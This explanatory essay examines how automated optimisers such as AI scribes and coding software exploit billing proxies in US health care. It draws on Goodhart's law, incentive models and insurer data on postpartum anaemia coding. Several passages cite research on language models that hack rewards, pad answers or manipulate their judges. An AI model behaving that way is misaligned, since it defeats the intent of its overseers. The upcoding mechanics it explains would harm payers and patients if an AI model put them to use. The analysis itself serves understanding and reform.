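# How automated optimisers exploit measures in institutions, and structural reforms to limit it

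## Measures, intended outcomes and automated optimisers

Institutions often cannot observe the outcome they want, so they pay, rank or regulate by something they can count. People and firms then find ways to raise the count without improving the outcome, and software that searches for a higher score can find more of them. Suppose a woman gives birth in a hospital in the United States and loses some blood. Software scans her record, finds a low blood count and proposes a further diagnosis, acute posthaemorrhagic anaemia (a shortage of red blood cells after bleeding). The hospital adds the diagnosis to the bill and the insurer pays a higher rate for the stay, though the diagnosis does not change her treatment. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, found claims to Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers that fit this pattern.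 At some hospitals, the diagnosis became much more common while blood transfusions barely increased.

The diagnosis code here is a proxy, a measurable quantity that an institution uses in place of the outcome it wants. The intended outcome is what the payment or rule is meant to bring about, in this case more money for patients who need more care. An automated optimiser is software, or an organisation using it, that searches for actions that raise a given score or revenue. Proxy exploitation means raising the proxy without a matching gain in the intended outcome, and it can be legal. Nautilus' *Are Healthcare Metrics Hurting Healthcare?* (2018) gives the example of eighteenth-century Britain, where the tax on a house depended on its number of windows. That number was a fair guide to the house's size until owners bricked up some of their windows. The owners wanted to lower the proxy rather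 than raise it, but the logic is the same. They used a loophole, a way to comply with the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose.

A hospital can defeat the purpose of a measure without reporting anything false. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026), which models hospitals that adapt to the rules they face, distinguishes two gaps. The "coding wedge" is the difference between a patient's true clinical complexity and the billing group the hospital reports. The "measurement wedge" is the difference between the true clinical value of care and the performance score that determines bonuses. Upcoding, or coding a patient or service as more severe or complex than the facts support, creates a coding wedge. Turning away very sick patients to improve mortality figures creates a measurement wedge, even though every figure the hospital reports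 may be accurate.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The problem is usually called Goodhart's law, a name the British economist Charles Goodhart introduced at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography lists his paper, "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", as the first to refer to the law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

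Goodhart had central banks in mind. In the early 1970s they began to use the quantity of money to guide their efforts to control inflation, and each country chose the measure of money that had until then tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom could explain some of this, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen. In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart calls the law a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation. He adds that people who set targets like to show that they have met them, and so may be lenient about manipulation that they can see.

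The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an open-science glossary entry, correctly credits her, though many writers attribute the sentence to Goodhart.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, made a broader claim at about the same time, though versions of it go back to 1969. He wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's law thus predicts damage to both the indicator and the activity it measures. Goodhart's law predicts that the statistical relationship between a measure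 and an outcome will fail, which can happen without anyone cheating or the outcome itself getting worse.

Campbell's examples show the difference. In Texarkana, contractors who gave extra lessons to struggling pupils were paid according to gains in test scores, and they taught the answers to items on the final test. They defended this by saying that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Some police departments were judged by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some that other people had committed, so the pressure on a statistic changed the sentences people served. Medical billing allows both kinds of damage, because a hospital can corrupt the data by inflating a diagnosis and can also harm care by choosing a treatment because it pays better.

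Measures can be useful even if both laws hold. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a metric that helps to improve a system until further optimisation becomes ineffective or harmful.

### Who pays whom in American health care

A clinician sees the patient and writes a note. The clinician's practice or the hospital translates the record into standard diagnosis and procedure codes (a step called coding) and sends a claim to whoever covers the patient. The payer may be a private insurer, funded by premiums from employers and workers, or the government. The main government programmes are Medicare, for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, and Medicaid, for people on low incomes. *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud* (Leder-Luis and Malani, 2025) puts government spending on health insurance at nearly $2 trillion a year and private insurers' spending at nearly as much.

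Health care is paid for in two basic ways. Fee-for-service pays for each visit, procedure or hospital stay. More complex visits earn more, and the payment for a hospital stay depends on its diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category that can move up when the claim lists a secondary diagnosis such as anaemia. Capitation pays a fixed amount per person covered, whatever care that person receives. Paying the same amount for everyone would reward insurers for avoiding sick people, so the payer scales the amount by a risk score based on the person's age, sex, diagnoses and similar data. The US government pays private insurers this way to cover Medicare members through its Medicare Advantage programme.

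The form of payment determines who gains from a longer list of diagnoses. Under fee-for-service, the extra revenue goes straight to clinicians and hospitals (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025, *Policy brief*). In Medicare Advantage it goes to the insurer, and clinicians receive a share only if their contract provides for one. "Upcoding" in fee-for-service therefore usually means billing for a higher level of visit or for more services, while in Medicare Advantage it means adding diagnoses that raise the risk score. Many Medicare Advantage insurers still pay doctors per visit, so an insurer can profit from the diagnoses in a note and lose money on the visit code that the same note supports.

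### From a better record to a false bill

Public argument about billing software runs together four different things, and the extra anaemia diagnosis could belong to more than one of them.

The patient may really have had the condition, and a busier doctor or a slower coder would have missed it. According to Dai and colleagues, clinicians often leave out longstanding conditions, understate how hard a decision was, or skip the detail that coding rules require. Software that fills these gaps raises a payment that was too low under the payer's own rules. It might also improve care if recording a condition prompts someone to treat it sooner.

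Alternatively, the blood count may have fallen, but the rules leave room for argument about whether the fall should be coded. When the anaemia study appeared, Keisha Downes, a vice president at the hospital group Beth Israel Lahey Health, objected to its use of transfusions as the test. According to the trade publication HealthLeaders, she argued that the national coding guidelines call for recording a diagnosis that required clinical evaluation or a diagnostic procedure, as well as one that required treatment. On that reading, a doctor who assesses the anaemia and orders a repeat blood test has done enough. The guidelines also forbid coders to report an abnormal laboratory result unless the doctor indicates that it matters clinically. Software can help a hospital meet both conditions by drafting the sentence for the doctor to approve. Whether the hospital is then following the rule or exploiting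 it depends on what the higher payment is for, which the wording of the guidelines does not settle.

Upcoding is more clear-cut, at least in principle. *Lesson 1*, a training course from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), defines it as using an inaccurate code to increase payment. Leder-Luis and Malani give the example of the hospital company Columbia/HCA, which billed for severe pneumonia when it had treated simple pneumonia. In the maternity ward, the equivalent would be coding anaemia for a patient whose results and symptoms met no accepted criteria for it.

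Last, a provider may bill for care that nobody gave, such as a transfusion that never took place. A CMS fact sheet on Medicaid lists this separately from billing for unnecessary services. Ambulance companies have charged for journeys that no patient made.

Leder-Luis and Malani fit most of this into one scheme. They compare the care the payer considers appropriate, the care the provider delivers and the care on the bill, and they count any mismatch as fraud in an economic sense. Billing for an ambulance ride that never happened is then upcoding in which the true level of service is zero. It still helps people who check bills to treat phantom services separately, because whether an ambulance came is a simpler question than how anaemic a patient was. Leder-Luis and Malani also assume that the payer has already decided what care is appropriate, but when a rule is ambiguous, that decision is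 what is in dispute.

Fraud in the legal sense usually requires more than a wrong code. According to the CMS course, it requires intent to obtain payment and knowledge that the action is wrong. Abuse, the heading under which the course lists upcoding, does not require the same intent and knowledge. (The civil False Claims Act, the main federal statute for recovering such money, sets a lower standard of intent than the criminal law.) If software proposes a wrong code and a tired doctor approves it, the result may therefore be upcoding without being a crime.

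### Why claims data rarely settle the question

An insurer's analyst sees the codes, dates and charges on a claim, but not the blood count, the conversation at the bedside or the reason for adding the diagnosis. Joiner and Lin (2025) point out in *Shall we blame health IT for Medicare overpayments?* that bill inflation and complete coding leave similar patterns in claims data, so a rise in bills after a hospital adopts new technology could come from either.

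They turned instead to audits, in which a reviewer had already judged whether Medicare had paid too much or too little. UMass Amherst's *Study of Medicare Claims Finds Electronic Medical Records Boost Hospital Bottom Lines* reports that, across 3.5 million audits covering about 70% of US hospitals, those with advanced electronic records had 11.7% fewer underpayments on average than those without, and no matching rise in overpayments. This is good evidence that technology can raise bills by making them more accurate, but weaker evidence about current software. The data run from 2009 to 2015, when the technology was a system for entering doctors' orders electronically. Comparing the bill with the medical record is also a weaker check once software drafts both.

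A public summary of the anaemia study blurs these distinctions. Wennberg and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to determine clinical appropriateness or the intent of hospitals in specific situations. *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's summary of their work, calls the practice upcoding. Insurers have an interest in using that word, and hospitals have an interest in describing the practice as "accuracy".

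National totals are no more precise. Leder-Luis and Malani can place the cost of health care fraud only somewhere between $10 billion and $200 billion a year. The lower figure is roughly twice what the federal government recovers, and the upper is roughly twice its known improper payments, not all of which are fraud. (They double both because the government covers about half of insurance spending.)

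### What automation changes

Hospitals wanted higher payments long before they had language models, but they were held back in part by the cost of coding, since someone has to find the supporting facts and write them down. Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin found evidence that this cost, as well as the revenue at stake, influences how often hospitals give Medicare patients the best-paid codes. After a 2008 reform, hospitals could earn more from Medicare simply by specifying a patient's type of heart failure, but they captured only around half of the money available. Most of the difference between hospitals came from how well they could get the details from their doctors.

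Software removes much of that obstacle. An ambient scribe, an AI tool that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, captures the details without the doctor having to type them. Coding software then analyses the note together with laboratory results and lists of past problems, and proposes diagnoses that a person might not have had time to look for. Each further attempt costs very little. The software can also check every record, not just the promising ones, against the whole rulebook. Once someone updates the software, it can immediately apply a newly profitable reading of a rule to all of a hospital's patients, while a human coding department would need training sessions and some months to make the same change.

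The same ability serves honest and dishonest ends, so it is hard to regulate agents by how capable they are. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, model a billing agent with the equation *a* = λ*G* + *r*, where *a* is the agent's push on the general level of billing, *G* is the gap between the appropriate level and the current one, and λ is how strongly the agent responds to that gap. The remainder, *r*, includes responses to exploitable ambiguities in the rules. Recording a missed condition is part of λ*G*. Ross and colleagues argue that a more capable agent is better at correcting clear cases of undercoding and also finds more ambiguities to use. Insurers' software has the same two components, since it can reject bills that are too high and bills that merely look unusual. The argument is plausible but conceptual, because the paper's experiments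 used simulated financial markets and did not test the equation on billing.

An automated optimiser does not need goals of its own. A model can learn to look for loopholes if its training rewards it for a score inside a system of rules. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes this as learning to search "the gap between technical compliance and institutional intent". It is an example of what researchers call reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high training reward by means that its designers did not intend. An organisation can produce a similar result with software that has not learned to look for loopholes. For example, a hospital might try several brands of scribe software and keep whichever brings in the most revenue. The hospital then selects for revenue every time it renews the contract, even though the software may only write thorough notes and no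 manager need want a false bill. Vendors understand that customers compare their products on revenue. In July 2025, Ambience Healthcare advertised that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance", which Dai and colleagues contrast with the industry's earlier talk of saving doctors time.

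## Why cheaper and stronger optimisation widens the gap

A hospital that tries several scribes and keeps the one that earns most is optimising for a proxy, and so is a payer that gives bonuses to the hospitals with the best scores. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways such optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. Their paper contains no billing cases, so the billing examples below are illustrations.

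### Four ways a proxy fails

Regressional failure comes from ordinary measurement error. Suppose an insurer offers home nursing to the patients with the highest severity scores. Some of them are very sick, while others are moderately sick but have records that overstate their illness. In the simplest model, the score equals true severity plus normally distributed random noise. If the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance of true severity, a patient who scores ten points above average is typically only eight points sicker than average. The chosen patients are still sicker than the rest, so the programme does some good. Every inexact measure has this flaw, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of artificial agents, calls it the easiest to beat. Anyone who knows the size of the error can adjust the scores for it.

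Extremal failure happens outside the range in which anyone checked the proxy. Suppose a payer estimates how much each further diagnosis adds to the cost of care, using records that doctors typed by hand, with about four diagnoses each. Then software starts to list fifteen. The payer's formula may always have been a simplification that was close enough for four diagnoses but badly wrong for fifteen. Or the extra diagnoses may come from a different process, such as copying old problem lists, and have little to do with current illness. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this second possibility to a gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Extremal failure is harder to foresee than regressional failure because the ordinary data give little sign of it.

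Causal failure occurs when someone tries to improve an outcome by changing something that only correlates with it. Careful doctors may write long notes and also catch complications early. If a regulator then demands long notes, or a hospital buys software that lengthens them, the notes get longer but complications don't fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar failure in training language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. A regulator can cause this sort of failure without misunderstanding anything. Someone who sites windmills using an accurate map of wind speeds will find the map wrong afterwards, because the windmills slow the wind.

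Adversarial failure needs another party with aims of its own. Say a payer set its supplement for anaemia at a time when doctors had no financial reason to order a second blood test. Once the supplement exists, a hospital can order the test, satisfy the coding rule and collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the story (possibly a legend) that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. The reward gives the agent a reason to change something that had held steady when the regulator chose the measure. An adversary can also aggravate the other failures deliberately, for example by searching for the patients whose scores err furthest upwards. (Trained language models show a similar range of behaviour, from padding their answers to manipulating the judge, according to Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large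 Models*.)

These failures often occur together, and fixing one may not fix another. Discounting the scores deals with random noise, but a hospital that learns the size of the discount can code more aggressively to offset it. Software worsens regressional and extremal failure by examining more options. It worsens adversarial failure by cutting the cost of the search, and economists have a method for working out the effect of that lower cost.

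### What happens when exploitation gets cheaper

Economists treat the problem as one of how a principal, such as an employer or an insurer, should pay the agent who does the work. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that pay tied to anything other than the principal's real objective will not, in general, give the agent the best incentives. This holds even when the agent does not mind risk, so the unfairness of paying people according to luck is not the only problem.

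Holmstrom and Milgrom's model in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. Prendergast's (1999) review explains that paying for some tasks draws effort away from the unpaid ones, so theory predicts no performance pay in jobs where workers can easily shift their effort.

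A stripped-down model in the same tradition shows what automation changes. A payer rewards a hospital according to a measure *m*, which is the sum of real quality *q* and exploitation *g*:

m = q + g

The hospital receives *b* for each unit of the measure. Quality costs it c_q·q²/2 and exploitation costs it c_g·g²/2, so each further unit of either costs more than the last. The hospital adds quality until the next unit would cost as much as it earns, and it does the same with exploitation. This gives:

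q = b/c_q and g = b/c_g

Society gains the quality and bears both costs. The payment drops out of the sum, since it only moves money from the payer to the hospital. Net social value is therefore:

q − c_q·q²/2 − c_g·g²/2

A higher *b* buys more quality in proportion to *b*, but the costs rise with the square of *b*. Net value is greatest at:

b* = c_g/(c_g + c_q)

If exploitation were impossibly expensive, *b* would be 1 and the hospital would receive the full value of each unit of quality. The best payment falls further below 1 as exploitation gets cheaper. The figures in the table are hypothetical, with c_q fixed at 1.

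| Situation | c_g | Payment per unit, b | Quality, q | Exploitation, g | Measure, m | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| After automation, same payment | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4.0 | −0.80 |
| After automation, payment reset | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

When automation cuts c_g from 4 to 0.25 and the payer leaves *b* unchanged, the measure quadruples but patients receive the same care. The hospital's spending on exploitation rises from 0.08 to 1.28 because exploitation is now so cheap that the hospital does sixteen times as much of it. Its payments minus its costs still rise from 0.40 to 1.60, which gives it a reason to buy the software. The payer spends 3.20 instead of 0.80 for the same quality of care.

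Cutting *b* to 0.2 stops the loss, but quality falls to a quarter of its old level and net value reaches only 0.10, compared with 0.40 before automation. When exploitation is easier, incentives should therefore be weaker, for example a larger fixed payment with a smaller bonus, but even the best weak incentive achieves less than the old one did. The measure is 1.0 both before automation and after *b* is cut, so a payer who watched nothing else would think that little had changed.

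Automation does damage in this model only if it cuts the cost of exploitation by a larger factor than the cost of good care. If software also made quality sixteen times cheaper, the best *b* would stay at 0.8 and net value would rise to 6.40. A larger cut in the cost of exploitation seems likely in billing, because software can rewrite a note much more easily than it can care for a patient, but this is an assumption about technology and does not follow from the algebra.

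The model probably overestimates the waste because it sets no limit on exploitation. A real hospital eventually runs out of diagnoses that a patient's record could support. If exploitation in the second row could not exceed 1.0, net value would be about 0.36, only slightly below its starting value. The payer would still spend 1.44 instead of 0.80, but most of the harm would be a transfer to hospitals from people who pay premiums and taxes, with little loss of real resources.

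However, the model may understate the harm to patients. In the model, the hospital can exploit the measure more without giving up any quality, but a doctor who spends ten minutes approving suggested diagnoses has ten minutes less for other work. Prendergast describes this shift of effort, which would make *q* fall as *g* rises.

### When the outcome itself gets worse

In the worked example, quality never falls while the payment stays the same, but a stronger form of Goodhart's law holds that it can. If people optimise a proxy hard enough, the outcome it stands for gets worse, perhaps worse than if nobody had optimised at all. The idea draws heavily on machine learning, where a model trained for too long on a fixed set of examples often gets worse at new ones while its training score still improves. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that a similar decline is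 a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems under continued optimisation. They rely on two mechanisms, heavy-tailed error and omitted variables.

An error has a heavy tail if very large values are uncommon but occur far more often than under a bell curve. Coding errors could well have heavy tails, because most doubtful secondary diagnoses change a payment slightly or not at all, but a few move a stay into a much more expensive DRG.

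*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) defines the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error, and examines what happens to G when someone keeps only the options with the highest M. Stronger optimisation means keeping a smaller fraction. A coder who picks the highest-scoring of ten ways to write up a hospital stay keeps the top 10%, while software that picks from a thousand keeps the top 0.1%.

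This strictness hardly matters when goals and errors are normally distributed. The correlation between measure and goal among the surviving options shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. By the paper's rule of thumb, if a measure starts with a correlation of 0.99, problems begin when about one option in 50 billion survives.

When errors follow a power law, and so have heavy tails, much weaker selection can do harm. With the same correlation of 0.99, keeping fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Keeping the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

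Suppose a goal lies between 0 and 1, and we keep only the options that score above 2. A worthless option needs an error above 2 to pass, while a perfect one needs an error above 1. Under a power law, errors that pass a threshold exceed it on average by an amount proportional to the threshold, so the worthless options overshoot by more. With a decay exponent of 3.5, the surviving worthless options score 3.33 on average and the perfect ones 2.67, so a higher score among survivors is a sign of a worse option.

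Even this leaves no one worse off than before they started selecting. As the bar rises further, the goal has less effect on which options clear it, and the average outcome falls back to that of a random pick. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for training language models. Heavy-tailed error can wipe out the entire gain from optimisation. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper bound, optimisation can increase true value without limit.

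The outcome can end up below its starting point only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors. Selecting on the measure then drives the expected goal towards minus infinity, even though the errors average zero at every level of the goal. In billing, the nearest equivalent might be a hospital that spends little on care and a lot on documentation, so that its least valuable stays have the largest errors.

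*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives another example, in which large errors accompany small values of the goal and selection pushes the goal to its minimum. Oddly, the goal falls faster here when the tail is lighter. A payer therefore cannot judge how dangerous a measure is from tail thickness alone, because how the error varies with the goal may matter more.

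The meaning of "strong Goodhart effect" has changed between papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it for a negative correlation between measure and goal among the top options. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve it for cases where the goal falls to its minimum. Neither definition quite matches the popular claim that heavy optimisation is worse than none, and a proof of one of these three effects does not by itself establish the others.

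### What the measure leaves out

An optimiser can also do harm through an error-free measure that omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources, several valuable attributes, and a proxy that counts only some of them. It proves that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could still reduce it and spend the freed resources on an attribute that counts.

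How much harm this does depends on the starting point. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows this with an example in which the two attributes are happiness and beauty. Suppose instead that they are the thoroughness of a hospital's records (*x*) and the time its staff spend at the bedside (*y*). Neither can go below zero, total value is *x* + *y*, and the hospital can achieve any combination for which 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The highest possible total is about 6.64, with about 3.32 of each. An optimiser that counts only records pushes *x* to about 4.25 and *y* to zero, so staff spend no time at the bedside and the total is about 4.25. That is a loss for a hospital that began with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a slight gain for one that began with 2 of each, a total of 4.

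Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give an exact condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually does arbitrarily large harm. Roughly, it requires that no attribute can be pushed to an extreme, within the resource limits, while total value stays above a given level. In a philosophy paper, Neth objects to this condition from both sides.

It is too weak, because the damage follows only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The floor at zero protected the hospital that began with 2 of each. It is also too strong, because it excludes every scale of value with a worst possible level, and proxies can fail on those scales too.

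Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, compares the end state with the present. It holds if some attribute omitted from the proxy is currently above its minimum, and if every attainable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. If the condition holds, maximising the proxy must eventually make things worse than they are now. It is fairly easy to apply to a hospital, where the question is whether a ward whose staff gave no unmeasured attention would be worse than today's wards, however good its records. Most patients would presumably say it would.

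This argument is better than the original, but it is still about the long run. It gives no rate, and true value may rise for a long time before it falls, or fall at once. A real hospital may never reach the end state, because licensing rules, lawsuits and doctors' own standards keep many unmeasured parts of care well above zero. Neth notes that the model also leaves out uncertainty and strategic interaction, so it does not cover a payer who sees the bills rising and changes the rules.

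Neth distinguishes three kinds of proxy. Some count only part of what matters, like a hospital score that includes infections but ignores pain. Others count everything that matters but combine it too simply, for instance by giving each item equal weight. Correlated proxies count something that has no value in itself but tends to accompany what does. A diagnosis code is mostly of this third kind, since nobody wants more anaemia codes for their own sake.

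Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built their model for proxies that include only some of the attributes that matter. Neth shows that the theorem about omitted attributes also covers correlated ones. The theorem does not apply to a proxy that includes every attribute but weights them wrongly, so a payment formula with poorly chosen weights needs a separate argument.

An obvious response is to keep changing the proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work. Their method rewards whichever attribute currently matters most, trades it off against whichever matters least, and holds the others constant. Neth replies that anyone able to do this could measure every attribute and would hardly need a proxy. Neth's more modest suggestion is to optimise the best available proxy and stop when things start to get worse. This requires noticing only the direction of change, though even that is hard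 when the harm arrives late or has several possible causes.

### How far the strong claim reaches

Maier and colleagues combine the two mechanisms. They argue that every formal objective omits part of what its designers want. The error can grow along any omitted dimension, so its distribution is unlikely to have a thinner tail than the goal's. Nobody can locate the breaking point in advance because nobody can write down the true goal. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

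The claim about tails is the weakest step. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions. Not knowing how heavy a tail is justifies caution, but it is not evidence that the tail is heavy. Their argument about the breaking point also applies less well to billing than to human preferences in general. A payer cannot write down everything it means by appropriate care, but it can get some warning from transfusions, deaths and repeat admissions.

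Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the tails by examining the scores that reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, gave to tens of thousands of pieces of text. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one set, from random text, was ambiguous. This gives some hope that ordinary proxies will stay reliable, but the hope is limited because Kwa and colleagues also think that the errors are probably not independent of quality, and their reassuring theorem assumes independence.

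Many proxies may also stay useful under pressure for other reasons. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that if the goal and the error are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the error, the average goal keeps rising as optimisation increases. The correlation between measure and goal still approaches zero among the top options, which they call a benign Goodhart effect. A weaker correlation among a payer's highest-scoring hospitals therefore doesn't by itself show that the bonus does harm.

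The analogy with machine learning also provides mixed evidence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that very large neural networks usually perform best when they fit their training data perfectly, which older theories of overfitting did not predict.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective will tend to cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, a system whose capability is limited to the right degree produces valuable results.

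Optimisation is more worrying when the optimiser changes the conditions under which people validated the proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated software that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure used to choose the software underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate programs, the measure correlated strongly with the true goal, at 0.8. Yet the program with the highest measured score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the true goal, while the best candidate scored 56,539. They present the simulation as only suggestive, because the model is very simple and they chose its parameters themselves. A similar loop would arise in billing if a payer set next year's prices from claims that coding software had already shaped.

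None of these theorists studied billing data, so their work does not show whether a payer's codes are closer to the benign cases or the harmful ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which uses Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms, adds that these mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful or every increase in optimisation a mistake. It recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressure it will face. A payment formula fitted to notes that doctors typed themselves has not been validated for notes drafted by software that takes payment into account.

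## From patient record to hospital bill

### How a conversation becomes a payment

Suppose a man has part of his bowel removed. The next morning, his surgeon asks about the pain, tells him that a test showed slightly too much acid in his blood, and says the team will repeat the test. This two-minute conversation may raise the price of his stay by thousands of dollars.

An ambient scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and transcribes it. A language model rewrites the transcript as a note under standard headings, such as the history of the illness, the physical examination, and the assessment and plan. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) describes how this works in Abridge, a scribe that more than 150 American health systems use. Abridge also draws on earlier notes and on diagnoses already in the record, so a note can include things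 that nobody mentioned during the visit. The doctor can edit the note but not the transcript, and can highlight any passage to see the words it was based on. In the hospital network that Aslim and colleagues studied, doctors who used a draft typically left 80 to 90% of its text unchanged.

Another program checks Abridge's drafts for statements that the transcript does not support. The company reports that the program catches 97% of invented content on an internal benchmark. It does not catch padding. If the surgeon mentioned the acid, the sentence about it passes the check, however little the acid mattered to the patient's recovery.

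Coding software then searches the note and the rest of the record for further diagnoses to bill. In this case it might propose acidosis (too much acid in the blood). A laboratory value alone does not justify a code, so the software or a member of staff asks the surgeon to confirm the diagnosis. The surgeon agrees with a click, and the code goes on the claim.

In the last step, a program sorts the stay into a DRG using the main diagnosis, the operation and any secondary diagnoses. CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* puts major bowel operations into DRGs 329 to 331. DRG 329 is for patients with a "major complication or comorbidity", 330 is for those with an ordinary one, and 331 is for those with neither. CMS decides which diagnoses count and how much, and a single word in the record can matter. Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) with a perforation and an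 abscess is an ordinary complication, but it becomes a major one if the record adds bleeding.

Medicare pays a base rate multiplied by a weight for each DRG, and many private insurers negotiate prices for the same categories. With a hypothetical base rate of $10,000 and weights of 1.7, 2.5 and 4.8, the hospital would receive $17,000 for the bowel operation without a complication, $25,000 with an ordinary one and $48,000 with a major one. If acidosis is the man's only complication, the surgeon's click adds $8,000 to the payment.

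One qualifying diagnosis is enough to move the stay up a tier, and a second of the same rank adds nothing. The software therefore earns most from patients whose records contain no complication at all, who are often the least sick. (A second diagnosis still has some value as insurance, in case the payer rejects the first.)

### The level of an office visit

Software can raise the price of an office visit in much the same way, though for much less money per visit. Doctors bill most visits at one of five levels, according to how long the visit took or how difficult the medical decisions were. Suppose a woman comes in about her diabetes, and the doctor also checks her blood pressure readings and decides not to change her tablets. A doctor typing in a hurry may record only the diabetes. Scribe software also records the blood pressure decision, which can justify billing the visit at a higher level.

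Medicare measures a doctor's work in relative value units. According to Aslim and colleagues, a simple visit of about 15 minutes counts as 1.30 units, and a complex one of about 45 minutes counts as 2.80. Doctors' contracts often include a bonus that depends on their total, so both the doctor and the employer gain when a visit is billed at a higher level. The scribe can also lower the bill when a doctor bills by time, because time spent writing the note counts towards the length of the visit, and the doctor may finish the note sooner.

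### Hospitals upcoded before they had AI

Medicare began to pay hospitals by DRG in 1983. At first, many conditions had a pair of DRGs, and patients went into the better-paid one if they had a complication or were at least 70. In 1988 Medicare dropped the age rule and recalculated its prices. As a result, the extra payment for a patient with a complication changed a lot for some conditions and only a little for others.

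The economist Leemore Dafny used these differences as a natural experiment in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (2005). Prices had changed because the rule about age changed, not because of new information about how sick patients were. If hospitals were recording only what they found, recorded complications should not have become more common specifically in the conditions where they now brought in more money.

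The reform caused large price changes for 43% of Medicare admissions, and hospitals responded mainly by moving patients into the codes whose prices had risen most. For-profit hospitals did this more than others. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the newly profitable diagnoses, or that they gave these patients more intensive or better care.

This is strong evidence that payment rules influence coding even when people do all of it by hand, but it doesn't show that the added complications were false. Before 1988 a hospital had no financial reason to record a complication in a patient of 75, because age alone secured the higher price. Some of the later codes may therefore have described conditions that doctors had previously seen but not recorded.

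The trend continued long after the reform. Wennberg and colleagues cite a study of 2012 to 2016 that found higher payments and more stays with major complications, but no matching rise in the severity of disease. They also cite federal inspectors who found a steady move towards the most expensive Medicare categories between 2014 and 2019. Attributing recent increases to AI therefore requires evidence that coding has grown faster than it already was.

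### What the insurers found

Wennberg and colleagues work for Blue Health Intelligence, a data company owned by the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers. Their March 2026 study covered hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025 for conditions whose DRGs have more than one tier. They called a stay complex if its DRG indicated a complication or comorbidity. In the tenth of hospitals where the share of complex stays grew most, it rose from 46.8% to 59.8%, compared with a rise from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest.

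They then compared hospitals where the coding of anaemia after childbirth had grown by more than 30% with the other hospitals. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Hospitals | Quarter | Births with coded anaemia | Births with a transfusion | Transfusions per 100 coded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth above 30% | Q2 2022 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 20 |
| Growth above 30% | Q1 2025 | 12.3% | 1.2% | 10 |
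| All others | Q2 2022 | 7.9% | 1.1% | 14 |
| All others | Q1 2025 | 8.2% | 1.1% | 13 |

Coded anaemia tripled at the fast-growing hospitals. Wennberg and colleagues describe transfusions as relatively flat, although the rate rose by half from a low base. Per 1,000 births, 83 more mothers were coded as anaemic and 4 more had a transfusion.

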